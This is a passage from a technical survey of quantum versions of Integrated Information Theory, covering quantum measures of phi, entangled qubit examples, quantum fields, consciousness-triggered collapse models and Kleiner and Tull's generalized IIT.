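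QID(ρ, σ) = max over i of pᵢ × [log₂ pᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log₂ qⱼ].

Here pᵢ are the probabilities of the states that make up ρ, and qⱼ are those for σ. Pᵢⱼ is the probability that a measurement would find a system in state i of ρ to be in state j of σ. If ρ and σ are mixtures of the same states, Pᵢⱼ is 1 when i and j match and 0 otherwise, and the formula reduces to the classical one.

The extra term matters for superpositions. Suppose σ is a qubit that is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. If ρ is certainly 0, the difference is log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 ibits. If ρ is the equal superposition +, a measurement would find 0 and 1 equally often, so the difference is −½ log₂ 0.9 − ½ log₂ 0.1 = 1.74 ibits.

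Compared with complete noise, any pure state of one qubit scores 1 ibit on the new measure, and any pure state of two qubits scores 2. The trace distance used in 2018 gives 1/2 and 3/4. Albantakis and colleagues regard the trace distance as useful to an experimenter who has to tell two states apart, whereas IIT needs a quantity that belongs to the system. But unlike the trace distance, the new measure has no upper limit, so matching IIT 4.0 also means that the value again grows without limit as the levels get finer.

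### Removing the effects of common inputs

The other change is in how the quantum version treats the units outside a mechanism. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a COPY-XOR gate, which has two input bits, A and B, and two output bits, C and D. C is a copy of A, and D is 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1.

Suppose B is 0 and we want to find its effect alone. If we replace A with a coin toss, the output CD is either 00 or 11, each with probability 1/2. By chance each would have probability 1/4, so B seems to specify 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 ibits. (The 2018 definitions also give B a φ of 1/2.) But B has no connection to C, and D is 1 half the time whatever B is when A is random. C and D agree because both depend on the same coin toss.

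Causal marginalization removes this correlation by replacing A with separate coin tosses for C and D. All four outputs then have probability 1/4, and B specifies nothing. IIT 4.0 does the same by applying independent noise to individual connections.

Albantakis and colleagues are a little too quick to call the correlation spurious. If B were 1, C and D would always disagree, so B determines *whether* the outputs agree. A defender of IIT can reply that A and B produce the agreement together, and that IIT's analysis of the pair includes this joint effect. But if "C and D agree" were a unit, B alone would fix that unit's state and have 1 ibit. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that φ depends on how one factors the system into parts. They call this factorization problem serious but leave it aside.

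In a quantum system, separate noise for every output qubit would also destroy entanglement, which no set of independent inputs could reproduce. The calculation therefore first finds which output qubits are entangled with each other. It treats each entangled group as a single unit, keeps its joint state, and removes correlations only between groups. This removes the agreement due to A's coin toss but preserves a Bell pair.

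This corrects half of the odd result about systems that do nothing. Two ordinary bits that always agree had a φ of 1/2 in the 2018 version, and now have zero. A Bell pair under the same dynamics has 2 ibits, although neither qubit acts on the other. Albantakis and colleagues describe such values as constraints of the quantum state on itself. This description is accurate, but it doesn't resolve the conflict with IIT's causal definition of existence.

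The sharp distinction between entangled and unentangled states also makes φ jump. A mixture of a Bell pair and complete noise is entangled only if the Bell pair has more than a third of the weight. Suppose the dynamics again do nothing. Just above a third, the most likely joint state has a probability of about 1/2 and φ is about 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 ibits. At a third, the rule removes the whole correlation and φ is zero, yet the density matrix and every measurable probability change smoothly across this threshold. A further problem is that physicists have no general practical test for which qubits are entangled in larger mixed states.

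### The CNOT gate with four different inputs

The quantum counterpart of COPY-XOR is the controlled-NOT (CNOT) gate, which flips the second qubit (the target) if the first (the control) is 1. The table gives φ on the effect side, in ibits, for four inputs. As before, + and − are the two equal superpositions of 0 and 1.

| Input AB | Output CD | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
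| 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| − and + | − and + | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| + and 0 | Bell state | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 and + | 0 and + | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first row matches the classical analysis of COPY-XOR exactly. A fixes C, which gives 1 ibit. The pair fixes both outputs, but the least damaging cut keeps the connection from A to C and loses only D, so the pair also has 1 ibit. (D alone would do equally well as the pair's effect, and Albantakis and colleagues break the tie by choosing the larger purview.)

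With − and + as inputs, the second qubit, B, controls the first, A, so B now has an effect by itself and A has none. Which qubit is the control therefore depends partly on the state, and no wiring diagram of the gate would show this.

The third row has no classical equivalent. The gate turns + and 0 into a Bell state, in which neither qubit has a definite state of its own. Every cut leaves only noise, so the pair has the full 2 ibits and the single qubits have none. In the last row, the qubits do not affect each other, and the pair adds no ibits to those of the single qubits. Each of the four rows totals 2 ibits, and the input determines how they are divided between the single qubits and the pair.

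The causes of an output differ from the effects of an input, even though the gate is reversible and is its own inverse. When the output is 1 and 1, D specifies a cause by itself, whereas B had no effect by itself. D = 1 means that exactly one of A and B was 1, which leaves two of the four possible inputs and gives 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 ibits. The asymmetry comes from IIT's assumption that units are independent of one another given their past, but not given their future. Albantakis and colleagues accept that the formalism therefore treats the two directions of time differently even when the dynamics do not. If φ is meant to be a basic physical quantity, this needs explaining, because the difference between past and future comes from the method of calculation and not from the gate.

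### Three entangled qubits

Three qubits can be entangled with one another in two fundamentally different ways. The GHZ state (after Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger) is a superposition of 000 and 111, and the W state is a superposition of 001, 010 and 100. Albantakis and colleagues analyse both states under dynamics that leave them unchanged, to isolate the structure that comes from entanglement.

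If we ignore one qubit of a GHZ state, the other two are a random choice between 00 and 11. They are correlated but not entangled, so causal marginalization removes the correlation. A single qubit is complete noise. The only constraint in the analysis therefore involves all three qubits. By the definitions, its φ is log₂ 8 = 3 ibits.

The W state has constraints on single qubits, on pairs and on the whole. Each qubit alone is 0 with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 by chance, which gives 2/3 × log₂(4/3) = 0.28 ibits. Every pair also specifies something, because any two qubits remain entangled when we ignore the third.

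A single number for total entanglement would not show these differences. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the method could be useful in quantum information theory, whatever it implies about consciousness. They have released Python code for systems of two and three qubits.

### From one mechanism to a whole system

All these values describe mechanisms. The 2023 paper does not define φ_s, which would show whether a set of qubits forms one system, or Φ, which would give that system's amount of consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues think the quantum version could in principle be extended to include both, but they identify two questions that have to be answered first.

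One question is whether IIT can allow a mixed state. IIT requires a substrate to be in a specific state, which rules out a statistical ensemble. In quantum mechanics, however, the same density matrix can describe either someone's ignorance of the state or a system that is entangled with something else. Albantakis and colleagues apply the CNOT gate to an even mixture of 00 and 11. The pair then has an effect of 1 ibit, because the second qubit is certain to end as 0. The same mixture arises if the pair belongs to a GHZ state with a third qubit. Including the third qubit preserves that effect and adds causes and effects that span all three qubits.

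Particles in warm matter constantly collide with their surroundings and become entangled with them, so the atoms of a brain are in mixed states. If only pure states qualified, hardly any ordinary object could be conscious at its finest grain. Allowing mixed states would require explaining in what sense they are specific.

The other question is whether a qubit persists as the same unit, so that feedback can return to it. A neuron remains the same cell while its activity changes, but it is less clear what stays the same in a qubit. For example, if two identical photons exchange their states, the result is the same as if they had exchanged places. Whether anything passed between units then depends on whether the units are the photons or the places.

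Work since 2023 has not supplied a value of integrated information for whole quantum systems. In *More on quantum measuring systems and the holographic principle*, Konishi (2024) looks for complexes in a model of quantum measurement, but derives them from a table of transition probabilities for the model's particles, as in classical IIT. In the 2026 revision of their paper, McQueen and colleagues still defer further claims about superpositions of conscious states to a more general IIT, "once properly developed".

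### The cause of a measurement result

The new φ covers reversible dynamics. The formalism can find effects for all finite-dimensional quantum maps, but it finds causes by running the dynamics backwards, which is impossible for a measurement. The *Reply to Rourk* therefore describes the formalism too broadly, as applying to all such maps.

Working out what a qubit's state specifies about a measurement result is straightforward. A qubit in the superposition + will give 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it specifies nothing about the result. Working backward from the result is harder. If the result is 0, the qubit may have been in state 0, in +, or in any of infinitely many other states, and only state 1 is ruled out. Classical IIT would use Bayes' rule to find the probable causes, but Albantakis and colleagues know of no way to obtain the probabilities this requires.

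Even if all past states are equally likely, the value depends on which states are candidates. If the candidates are 0 and 1, the result 0 identifies the past state with certainty, which gives 1 ibit. If the candidates are all pure states, the result 0 leaves an average past state that is 0 with probability 2/3, which gives 0.28 ibits. Before the measurement, both assumptions correspond to the same density matrix, that of complete noise, so the density matrix can't be used to choose between them.

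The answer also depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. If measurement involves a spontaneous collapse, the state afterwards specifies almost nothing about its cause. If hidden variables determine every result, it may specify a great deal. Albantakis and colleagues point out that if there is little cause information at the quantum level, larger grains could have the highest φ, as IIT predicts. The prediction would then depend on which interpretation is correct, which physicists have debated for a century.

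In the many-worlds interpretation, no collapse occurs and the universe as a whole evolves reversibly. This removes the technical problem, but a conscious system would then have to be part of the universal state with all its branches, whereas a person experiences only one branch. One could calculate φ within a branch, but Albantakis and colleagues see no principled reason for a fundamental theory to do so.

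### Spare qubits and ordinary gates

Most classical gates lose information. If an AND gate's output is 0, its inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10. A reversible quantum circuit has to preserve that information, so it needs at least one spare qubit, called an ancilla. The standard design uses three qubits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two.

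The circuit computes the same function as the ordinary gate but has a different causal structure. To find the effect of the first two qubits, IIT replaces the third with noise. The third then ends up random whatever the first two are, so they have no effect on it. An ordinary AND gate has no third input to replace with noise, so its two inputs do affect its output.

Albantakis and colleagues say that an analyst cannot leave out the spare qubits, because that would introduce an observer's point of view, and usually cannot hold them fixed as background either. The CNOT gate is an exception because it works the same way in both descriptions. This is a serious limitation because the new φ was meant to compare a quantum system with the neurons or transistors it forms. Such a comparison requires a way to derive the larger, irreversible mechanisms from reversible quantum dynamics, which IIT does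 not yet have.

In *Comment on Albantakis et al*, Rourk (2023) proposes a different extension, based on the hypothesis that electrons tunnel between large dopamine neurons through ferritin, an iron-storing protein, and help select which neurons fire. Rourk writes the mechanism's integrated information as an integral over time-varying inputs, which would in effect make IIT continuous at the scale of a brain. The values in the integral are unknown, and the formula includes no partition, so it cannot be used to test whether the mechanism is integrated in IIT's sense. The *Reply to Rourk* recommends starting with a simplified discrete model, since the neurons, electrons and inputs already seem to be discrete.

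### From qubits to quantum fields

Even a complete theory for qubits would be some way from fundamental physics. A laboratory qubit is usually a pair of energy levels that engineers have chosen from the many in an atom or a circuit. The underlying quantum fields have infinitely many degrees of freedom, so neither the classical nor the quantum formalism of IIT applies to them.

Fields also lack the separate parts that the calculation starts from. Two qubits can have states that are independent of each other. Witten (2018), in *Notes On Some Entanglement Properties Of Quantum Field Theory*, explains that the field in any region is entangled with the field in other regions, even in a vacuum. The entanglement between adjoining regions, such as the left and right halves of a room, is infinite because ever shorter wavelengths keep adding to it.

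Every state of the field has this entanglement, unlike a Bell pair, whose entanglement an experimenter can undo. According to *Lectures on entanglement, von Neumann algebras, and emergence of spacetime* (2025), a state in which the two halves of space were independent would have infinite energy, so the space of states does not factor into a left part and a right part. Fields such as the electromagnetic field have a further constraint. Gauss's law, for example, ties the electric field on a region's surface to the charge inside, so the states of neighbouring regions cannot be chosen independently, even if space is divided into a grid.

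None of these works discusses IIT, so their consequences for the theory are inferred here. The 2023 φ requires a list of units, each with its own state space, and regions of a quantum field do not provide such units. Dividing the field into a grid of finite cells makes the entanglement finite, but the result then depends on the cell size. Under dynamics that leave every state unchanged, cutting a pure state in two causes a loss of at least twice the entanglement between the halves, which accounts for the Bell pair's 2 ibits. For two fixed neighbouring regions, that loss would grow without limit as the cells shrink. Cutting off a single cell may cause only a finite loss, but the cell size then determines what the cut removes.

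Regions with a gap between them are less of a problem, since their states can be independent to any accuracy that matters in a laboratory. This is why physicists can treat two distant atoms as separate qubits. But independence across gaps would not be enough for a theory in which conscious systems fill space without gaps, which is how Barrett and colleagues read IIT.

The doubt about mixed states is also more serious for quantum fields. *The Role of Type III Factors in Quantum Field Theory* explains that mathematicians classify systems by the structure of their observable quantities. Qubits belong to type I, where a whole splits neatly into independent parts, while regions of a relativistic quantum field normally belong to type III, at the opposite extreme. *Entanglement and Open Systems in Algebraic Quantum Field Theory* points out that a type III system has no pure states. If only pure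 states were specific enough for IIT, no bounded region of a quantum field could be conscious, including the region that contains a brain.

*Pure state entanglement and von Neumann algebras* (2024) reports recent arguments that approximately accounting for gravity changes the classification of regions to type II. Some type II systems have a state of maximum entropy, which could perhaps replace IIT's uniform prior. But these systems still have no pure states, and nobody has defined φ for them.

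## Integrated information as a trigger of quantum collapse

Quantum mechanics has two rules for how a state changes. Under the Schrödinger equation, a state changes smoothly and predictably, and a superposition stays a superposition. When someone measures the system, however, the superposition collapses to one definite result, and the theory gives only the probability of each possible result. For example, a qubit in the superposition + becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability when measured.

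The measurement problem is that quantum theory doesn't specify which physical processes count as measurements. If a detector's atoms obey the Schrödinger equation, a detector that measures + ends up in a superposition of showing 0 and showing 1. Anyone who reads it should then be in a superposition of seeing 0 and seeing 1, which nobody has reported. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner called this absurd and suggested that consciousness causes collapse. He gave up the idea after learning about decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings hides the effects of superposition. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) calls the hypothesis discredited, while *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports a resurgence of interest in it.

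Wigner had no precise criterion for which systems are conscious, and IIT provides one. The quantum versions of IIT in the previous sections do not change the laws of physics, so two people who disagreed about a system's φ would still predict the same result for every experiment. If integrated information triggers collapse, their predictions would differ.

### A collapse rate that depends on entanglement

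In earlier collapse models, every particle has a tiny chance of spontaneously settling in one place, and large objects collapse quickly because they contain so many particles. Kremnizer and Ranchin (2014), in *Integrated Information-induced quantum collapse*, considered this dependence on size ad hoc and replaced size with integrated information. They define it as

Φ(ρ) = min S(ρ ‖ ρ₁ ⊗ ρ₂ ⊗ …),

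where ρ is the density matrix of the whole, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are those of its parts, and the minimum runs over ways of dividing the system. S is the quantum relative entropy, which measures how far the true state is from one in which the parts are unrelated. For two parts it equals the mutual information that Tegmark used. In a GHZ state of three qubits, splitting off one qubit costs 2 bits and separating all three costs 3, so Φ is 2. For the W state the formula gives 1.84 bits (the paper prints 1.17).

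This number enters the equation of motion:

dρ/dt = −(i/ħ)[H, ρ] + Σ hₙₘ(Φ) × (LₙρLₘ† − ½LₘLₙ†-type terms).

The first term is the ordinary Schrödinger evolution. In the second, the operators L determine which superpositions collapse, and the coefficients h determine how fast. Kremnizer and Ranchin choose operators that make objects settle into definite positions. They require all the coefficients to be zero when Φ is zero, but otherwise leave their form to be determined by experiment.

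The main objection based on IIT is that this Φ depends only on the system's present state, not on its dynamics. Three entangled qubits that never interact have a Φ of 2 bits, while a densely connected network has a Φ of zero if every unit is in a definite state. Kremnizer and Ranchin accept that their quantity might be unrelated to consciousness but think the collapse model would still be interesting.

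The model also has an internal problem, because Φ cannot exceed 2 bits for any system of qubits, however large. Φ is the information lost in the division that loses the least, and splitting off a single qubit never loses more than 2 bits. Two particles in a superposition of "both here" and "both there" already reach this limit, so a million particles in the same kind of superposition have the same Φ. If the collapse rate depended on Φ alone, both superpositions would last equally long, and the model would not explain why we never see large objects in two places. Adding up a separate contribution from each particle would solve this, but it would bring back the dependence on size.

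Taken literally, the formula also allows every factorization of the system. Tegmark's relabelling then gives every pure state a Φ of zero, so an isolated system in a pure state would never begin to collapse. The worked examples avoid this by keeping the original qubits as the parts.

### Why a ban on superposed consciousness would freeze it

In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, the philosophers David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen explore a model in which consciousness resists superposition. They do not endorse the model, and both are sympathetic to the many-worlds interpretation. The simplest version would forbid superpositions of consciousness, so any that began to form would collapse immediately. This has the same effect as measuring consciousness continuously, which makes the quantum Zeno effect a problem for this version.

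Suppose a qubit is turning smoothly from 0 to 1. Early on, it is in a superposition that is still almost entirely 0, so a measurement will almost certainly put it back at 0. With N equally spaced measurements along the way, the probability that it is found at 0 every time is

[cos²(90°/N)]ᴺ.

The probability that every measurement finds the qubit in its initial state is 78% for 10 measurements, 97.6% for 100 and 99.75% for 1,000. Under continuous measurement, the qubit never changes. If the same held for consciousness, nobody could wake from a nap, and consciousness could never have appeared in a universe that began without it.

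Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow superpositions of consciousness but make them unstable, using a method from the physicist Philip Pearle. Pearle compared collapse to two gamblers who have $60 and $40 and bet a dollar at a time on coin tosses until one of them has everything. The first gambler wins 60% of the time. In the same way, the weights of two superposed states fluctuate until one state has all the weight, and each state wins as often as standard quantum mechanics predicts. If a and b are the two states' values for the collapsing quantity, then on average, with no other dynamics, the interference between them fades as

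exp[−λ(a − b)²t/2],

where λ sets the overall speed. A difference twice as large makes the interference fade four times as fast.

Gradual collapse gives a system time to pass through a superposition and come out in a new state. Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, explain that λ has to lie between two limits. If it is too large, consciousness freezes again, and if it is too small, people would stay in superpositions long enough to notice. They say the value used in standard collapse models would also work for theirs. But λ multiplies a squared difference in position in the standard models and a squared difference in Φ in theirs, so the same number can't simply carry over.

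### Collapse of Φ or of the whole experience

In Okon and Sebastián's model, the quantity that collapses is Φ itself. Chalmers and McQueen object that if seeing blue and seeing green have the same Φ, a person looking at a screen in a superposition of blue and green would remain in a superposition of the two experiences. Okon and Sebastián reply that different results leave different traces in the surroundings, which then affect the observer's Φ. This reply helps little if the observer is in a dark, isolated room with only the screen.

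Kent (2020) gives a better reply in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*. Brains are noisy, and seeing blue and seeing green evoke different memories and associations, so the two values of Φ would almost never match exactly. Even a slight difference might cause rapid collapse. Whether it would be rapid enough depends on λ and on the Φ of a human brain, both of which are unknown.

Chalmers and McQueen use a richer quantity, the Q-shape, the full set of concepts with their repertoires and φ values. They take its quantum form from the 2018 version of IIT by Zanardi and colleagues. In the pair of units that swap states, 10 and 00 both have a Φ of 1 under IIT 3.0, but their Q-shapes differ because A specifies a different state for B in each case. Under the model, "Schrödinger's dyad", a pair of qubits in a superposition of 10 and 00, should gradually collapse into one of the two states even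 in perfect isolation.

Other ways of linking collapse to integrated information give a different result for the same two qubits:

| What determines collapse | Schrödinger's dyad | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Kremnizer and Ranchin's Φ | Qubits not entangled, so Φ is 0 | No |
| Φ in IIT 3.0 | Same value for 10 and 00 | No |
| Q-shape in IIT 3.0 | Different for 10 and 00 | Yes |
| Full structure in IIT 4.0 (2023) | Same for 10 and 00 | No |
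| IIT with the 2026 cap on φ_s | φ_s is 0, so not conscious | No |

The fourth row comes from McQueen and colleagues, who calculated that all four states of the dyad have the same structure in IIT 4.0 and therefore count as the same experience. Kent had already argued that IIT should assign identical experiences to networks that differ only in how their parts are labelled. An experiment on the dyad would thus test only one combination of IIT and collapse, and no result would rule out the others.

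### Matching collapse to differences in experience

Chalmers and McQueen want superpositions of very different experiences to collapse quickly and superpositions of similar ones to last longer. McQueen and colleagues prove that a single collapse operator cannot achieve this even for the dyad. The dyad's four states are like the corners of a square. States that differ in one qubit are neighbours, and states that differ in both are diagonally opposite and should be farther apart. A single operator gives each state one number, so it has to place all four on a line. If 00 is at zero, then 01 and 10 must be at equal distances on either side of it. The only point equally close to both is zero, so 11 would have to be there too, even though it should be farther from 00 than 01 and 10 are.

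Two operators solve the problem for the dyad, one for the value of each qubit. McQueen and colleagues say that the four Q-shapes span three dimensions, but the matrices they give lie in a plane. But a general law has to work for every system. By their count, it could need up to 99 operators for two qubits, and 385 for three classical units with three states each. Under IIT 4.0 it would also need an operator for each independent relation, and one five-unit network has more than 13,000 relations. This removes much of the appeal of a simple law connecting consciousness to physics, though it does not refute the model.

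### Proposed tests with photons, ions and people

An experimenter can test for collapse by putting a system into a superposition, isolating it and checking whether the interference that standard quantum mechanics predicts still appears. Kremnizer and Ranchin propose comparing systems of similar size with very different amounts of integrated information. These systems might be smaller than the objects needed to test ordinary collapse models.

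Quantum computers could provide both kinds of system. The quantum Fredkin gate, in which one qubit controls whether two others swap, is at the low end. If the control is in a superposition, the other two are in a superposition of swapping and not swapping. Experimenters built such a gate in 2016, and the superposition survived. Chalmers and McQueen point out that signals in this gate only move forward, so its Φ is probably zero and the result does not count against their proposal.

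They suggest two trapped ions as a system with feedback. The ions would exchange states through their shared vibration, and the pulses that cause the exchange would be in a superposition of acting and not acting. Persistent interference would rule out fast collapse of Q-shapes under standard IIT, although a defender could object that the vibration and the pulses are also part of the system.

McQueen and colleagues instead propose their pair of photons in a loop of optical cable. The photons never touch, so the pair is integrated only if the units are the places the photons pass through, not the photons themselves. McQueen and colleagues choose the places because IIT's principle of maximal existence favours the description with more integrated information. In a collapse model, this choice affects what a detector should record.

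Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because with the two operators that suit the dyad, consciousness-related collapse has the same mathematical form as ordinary noise that disturbs each photon's polarisation. An experimenter would have to show that the loss of interference changed with Φ while the noise stayed the same. In larger systems, where the effect might be stronger, nobody can calculate the Q-shapes needed for a prediction.

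The most direct test would put an isolated person into a superposition of two experiences. Interference would count heavily against the idea that consciousness causes collapse. If none appeared, something about people might cause collapse, but not necessarily their consciousness. Chalmers and McQueen consider running a detailed brain simulation on a quantum computer somewhat more feasible, though it would miss any effect that depends on biology.

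### What existing experiments exclude

In 2019, experimenters observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms. According to Chalmers and McQueen, such results rule out fast collapse triggered by simple properties such as position, mass or charge, and therefore any theory that combines fast collapse with consciousness in every particle. These results do not rule out slow collapse, or collapse that requires feedback between parts.

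Kent notes that an underground experiment appears to have excluded the most natural estimate of how fast gravity would cause collapse. This was possible because the proposal gave a definite rate. The models based on IIT leave λ free, so a negative result can only lower the upper limit on it. In the 2026 revision of their paper, McQueen and colleagues discuss only possible future tests of these models and cite no measured limit on λ.

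### Small systems, energy and superposed experiences

IIT attributes consciousness to very small systems, and experimenters keep extending superposition to larger ones. Chalmers and McQueen call it foolhardy to bet against this trend. They suggest a system might need a Φ above some threshold to be conscious, or that collapse might be slow. A threshold would depart from IIT, which has none, and small devices might exceed it anyway. In the 2018 quantum version, Φ can be enormous even in a small network of weakly interacting qubits. Slow collapse avoids conflict with experiments, but if it leaves people in large superpositions for long periods, the model no longer explains why they see definite results.

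Collapse also changes a system's energy. For example, confining a particle to a smaller region widens the spread of its momentum, which on average adds kinetic energy. Standard models keep this heating small by making collapse rare and not too sharp, and Chalmers and McQueen say their model could do the same. But the effect can't be zero. Collapse conserves energy in every state only if energy and the collapsing quantity can always be definite together, and such a quantity never changes under the Schrödinger equation. So if experience changes at all, collapse onto definite experiences must sometimes change the energy.

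Physicists have considered using a German cave that stays at 9 °C all year to set an upper limit on the heat that quantum collapse could produce. A similar limit would be much harder to obtain for a living brain, which produces its own heat.

Gradual collapse also requires people to be in superpositions of experiences, at least briefly, which Wigner found absurd. Okon and Sebastián think these superpositions would be too short to notice. Kent suggests that consciousness might lapse during a superposition. Chalmers and McQueen lean towards an unfamiliar kind of combined experience that nobody could report, which they consider a significant drawback. The drawback is greater for IIT, because the exclusion axiom in version 3.0 explicitly rules out an experience being a superposition of several partial ones. Calculating a Q-shape also requires identifying a state's causes, which IIT has no general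 way to do after a measurement, as *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* explains.

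## Kleiner and Tull's general mathematical form of the theory

Whether two superposed qubits would collapse on their own depends on the version of IIT. Kleiner and Tull define a "generalized IIT" that has IIT 3.0 and the 2018 quantum version as instances. To reach this definition, they separate the essential parts of the calculation from those that merely suit small networks of binary units, a distinction they think is hard to see because Tononi's group explains the theory mostly through examples.

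### What a generalized IIT needs

Anyone who wants to build a generalized IIT has to supply three ingredients:

- Physical systems: each system has a set of states, a list of subsystems and a list of ways to divide it. Every division comes with a cut version of the system.
- Experience spaces: every experience has an intensity, any two experiences have a distance between them, and one can scale an experience to any intensity.
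- Repertoires: each mechanism and purview have one repertoire for causes and one for effects, along with a rule for what these become when one divides the mechanism and purview.

Repertoires are elements of a simple experience space, so they also have intensities and distances. The list doesn't include bits, gates or probabilities, and repertoires don't have to describe anything causal. Kleiner and Tull include only what the algorithm needs, so any usual physical meaning of words like "cause" has to come from the particular instance of the theory.

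The algorithm repeats a single operation. It compares an item e with every cut version of it and takes the smallest distance,

φ(e) = min d(e, e_cut).

The algorithm selects the candidate with the highest φ as the "core" and sets its intensity to that φ. It first does this for each mechanism, where the candidates are the mechanism's possible purviews. The core cause and core effect, both scaled to the smaller of their φ values, form the mechanism's concept. The algorithm then repeats the selection over the whole system and its subsystems, each represented by its full set of concepts (its Q-shape). The core at this level is the conscious part of the system, its scaled Q-shape is the experience, and Φ is the intensity of that experience.

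This formulation is much shorter than the usual description of IIT 3.0, and its weak points are easy to find. Kleiner and Tull acknowledge that candidates can tie for the core, which can give Φ several values, as Hanson and Walker found. They also assume that every system has a finite number of subsystems.

### How closely the instances match

The two instances fill in the ingredients differently:

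| Ingredient | IIT 3.0 | Quantum version of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| State | One definite state per unit | Density matrix |
| Noise | Uniform distribution | Maximally mixed state |
| Cut | One-way | Two-way |
| Effect on several units | Product of the effects on single units | One joint state |
| Distance between repertoires | Earth mover's distance | Trace distance |

Kleiner and Tull intend to reproduce IIT 3.0 exactly, but they leave out one step, which they found in only one of the papers they consulted. It applies when a concept disappears after a cut, and it changes the result for the pair of units that copy each other. Cutting the connection from B to A removes A's cause and B's effect, but A still has its effect on B, and B still has its cause in A. Each concept has a φ of 1/2, and each lost repertoire has moved a distance of 1/2, so Φ is

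½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 1/2.

The omitted step compares a concept that has disappeared with a "null concept", which specifies neither a cause nor an effect. The two surviving repertoires then count as lost too, because a concept needs both a cause and an effect. This doubles Φ, the theory's measure of the amount of consciousness. Φ is then 1, the value McQueen and colleagues give for IIT 3.0.

More seriously, the formula that Kleiner and Tull print for the quantum cut replaces everything on one side with noise, including that side's influence on itself. Two qubits that never interact would then have a positive Φ, because every cut erases one of them. Their companion paper uses a two-way cut in which each side keeps its own dynamics, so Φ is zero for these qubits, as in the 2018 version.

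IIT 4.0 doesn't fit Kleiner and Tull's definition, because it identifies the conscious system before computing any concepts and adds relations between distinctions. One could presumably widen the definition to include these changes, but it currently covers only theories close to IIT 3.0.

### Continuous time and unlimited ranges

Kleiner and Tull use the freedom in their definition to answer Barrett and Mediano's objections. They replace the one-step table with a system's whole trajectory, partly to deal with memory, though Barrett and colleagues later found a gap in that part of the proposal. Trajectories also exist in continuous time, where there is no "next" state, so one has to choose which moment counts as the effect. Kleiner and Tull mention using the rate of change at the present moment or the state after a fixed interval, but they consider it most reasonable to take the limit as time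 goes to infinity.

Taking the limit over infinite time works badly even for the copying pair. Suppose each unit copies the other with probability 0.9, and an experimenter switches A on while B is random. B is on with probability 0.9 after one step. The signal weakens each time it is copied, so the probability that B is on is 0.54 after eleven steps. In the limit it is 0.5, which means A has no effect on B and φ is zero. Any system whose long-run behavior doesn't depend on its starting state would also score zero. If the units copy perfectly, B is certain to be on after every odd number of steps and random after every even number, so no limit exists. Kleiner and Tull say they do not find these definitions satisfactory as a general version of IIT. Using a fixed interval avoids the problem but requires someone to choose the interval.

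For quantities without limits, Kleiner and Tull replace the uniform distribution with a uniform *measure*, such as length along a line, which assigns a size to every interval without requiring the total to be 1. An average over an infinite line may still be infinite, so they average over a "sufficiently large" finite region around the current state. Suppose a unit switches on if a neighbouring voltage is between −5 and 5 millivolts, and we want to ignore that voltage. Averaging from −50 to 50 millivolts gives a probability of 0.1 that the unit switches on, while averaging from −500 to 500 gives 0.01. The definition doesn't determine which region is large enough, so the result still depends on an arbitrary choice of limits.

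Kleiner and Tull answer the objection about distances by proposing that the distance between two experiences should reflect how similar they feel to the person who has them. Researchers can already measure this for colours, so the choice of distance could be based on evidence instead of being arbitrary. But the algorithm also needs distances between the repertoires of photons and logic gates, and we can't get reports of similarity from those systems.

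Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) show in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* that the mathematical requirements for a distance function on experiences are also too easy to satisfy. If one function meets them, so does that function multiplied by any positive number. In IIT 3.0, doubling all the distances between repertoires would double every φ and quadruple Φ, because the formula for Φ multiplies a φ by a distance. Doubling would not change which system is conscious, but less uniform changes to the distances could.

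Kleiner and Tull also mention that IIT's distance function is not symmetric. It multiplies the distance between two repertoires by the intensity of the first, so the distance from a strong concept to one with zero intensity can be positive, while the distance back is always zero. It is hard to see how to interpret this as similarity between experiences. Kleiner and Ludwig propose a stricter test, in which a structure belongs to experience only if some aspect of experience changes exactly when the structure does. This test could help justify a distance, but it would not determine which physical parts make up the system that has the experience.

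### Boxes and wires

In the general definition, subsystems, cuts and repertoires are abstract ingredients. Tull and Kleiner (2020), in *Integrated Information in Process Theories*, show how to obtain them from a physical theory. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the arrows between them. Two arrows that meet end to end combine into a third, and every object has an arrow that leaves it unchanged. In a process theory, the objects are physical systems and the arrows are processes, and one can also place systems and processes side by side. (Mathematicians call this a symmetric monoidal category.)

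One can draw all of this as a diagram that runs from bottom to top. Each wire is a system and each box is a process. A box with no wire below it prepares a state. One special symbol ends a wire, which means that we discard that system, and another starts a wire with complete noise. In classical probability, discarding a unit means adding up the probabilities of its states, while in quantum theory it leaves the density matrix of the remaining system.

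The diagram of the copying pair has two crossing wires, one from A at the bottom to B at the top and the other from B to A. To find A's effect on B, we attach A's current state, "on", to the bottom of A's wire and noise to the bottom of B's, and discard the output at A. The wire with the noise ends in the discard symbol and can be removed. The remaining wire leads from "on" to B, so B will be on. If we keep the output at A instead, the remaining wire leads from noise to A, so A has no effect on itself. Turning the diagram upside down gives the causes. A crossing looks the same upside down, so A's cause is also B.

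To cut the pair, we draw the crossing twice. One copy receives A's state, with noise in place of B's, and we keep only its output at A. The other receives B's state, with noise in place of A's, and we keep only its output at B. Because the wires cross, both remaining outputs come from noise, so the cut destroys both concepts.

These steps are the same whether the wires carry bits or qubits, except that the distance between "on" and noise is the earth mover's distance for bits and the trace distance for qubits. Here both give 1/2. The same method works for any physical theory whose processes can be combined, discarded, replaced by noise, compared and reversed in this way. Tull and Kleiner also apply it to systems that are partly quantum and partly classical, which neither earlier version covered.

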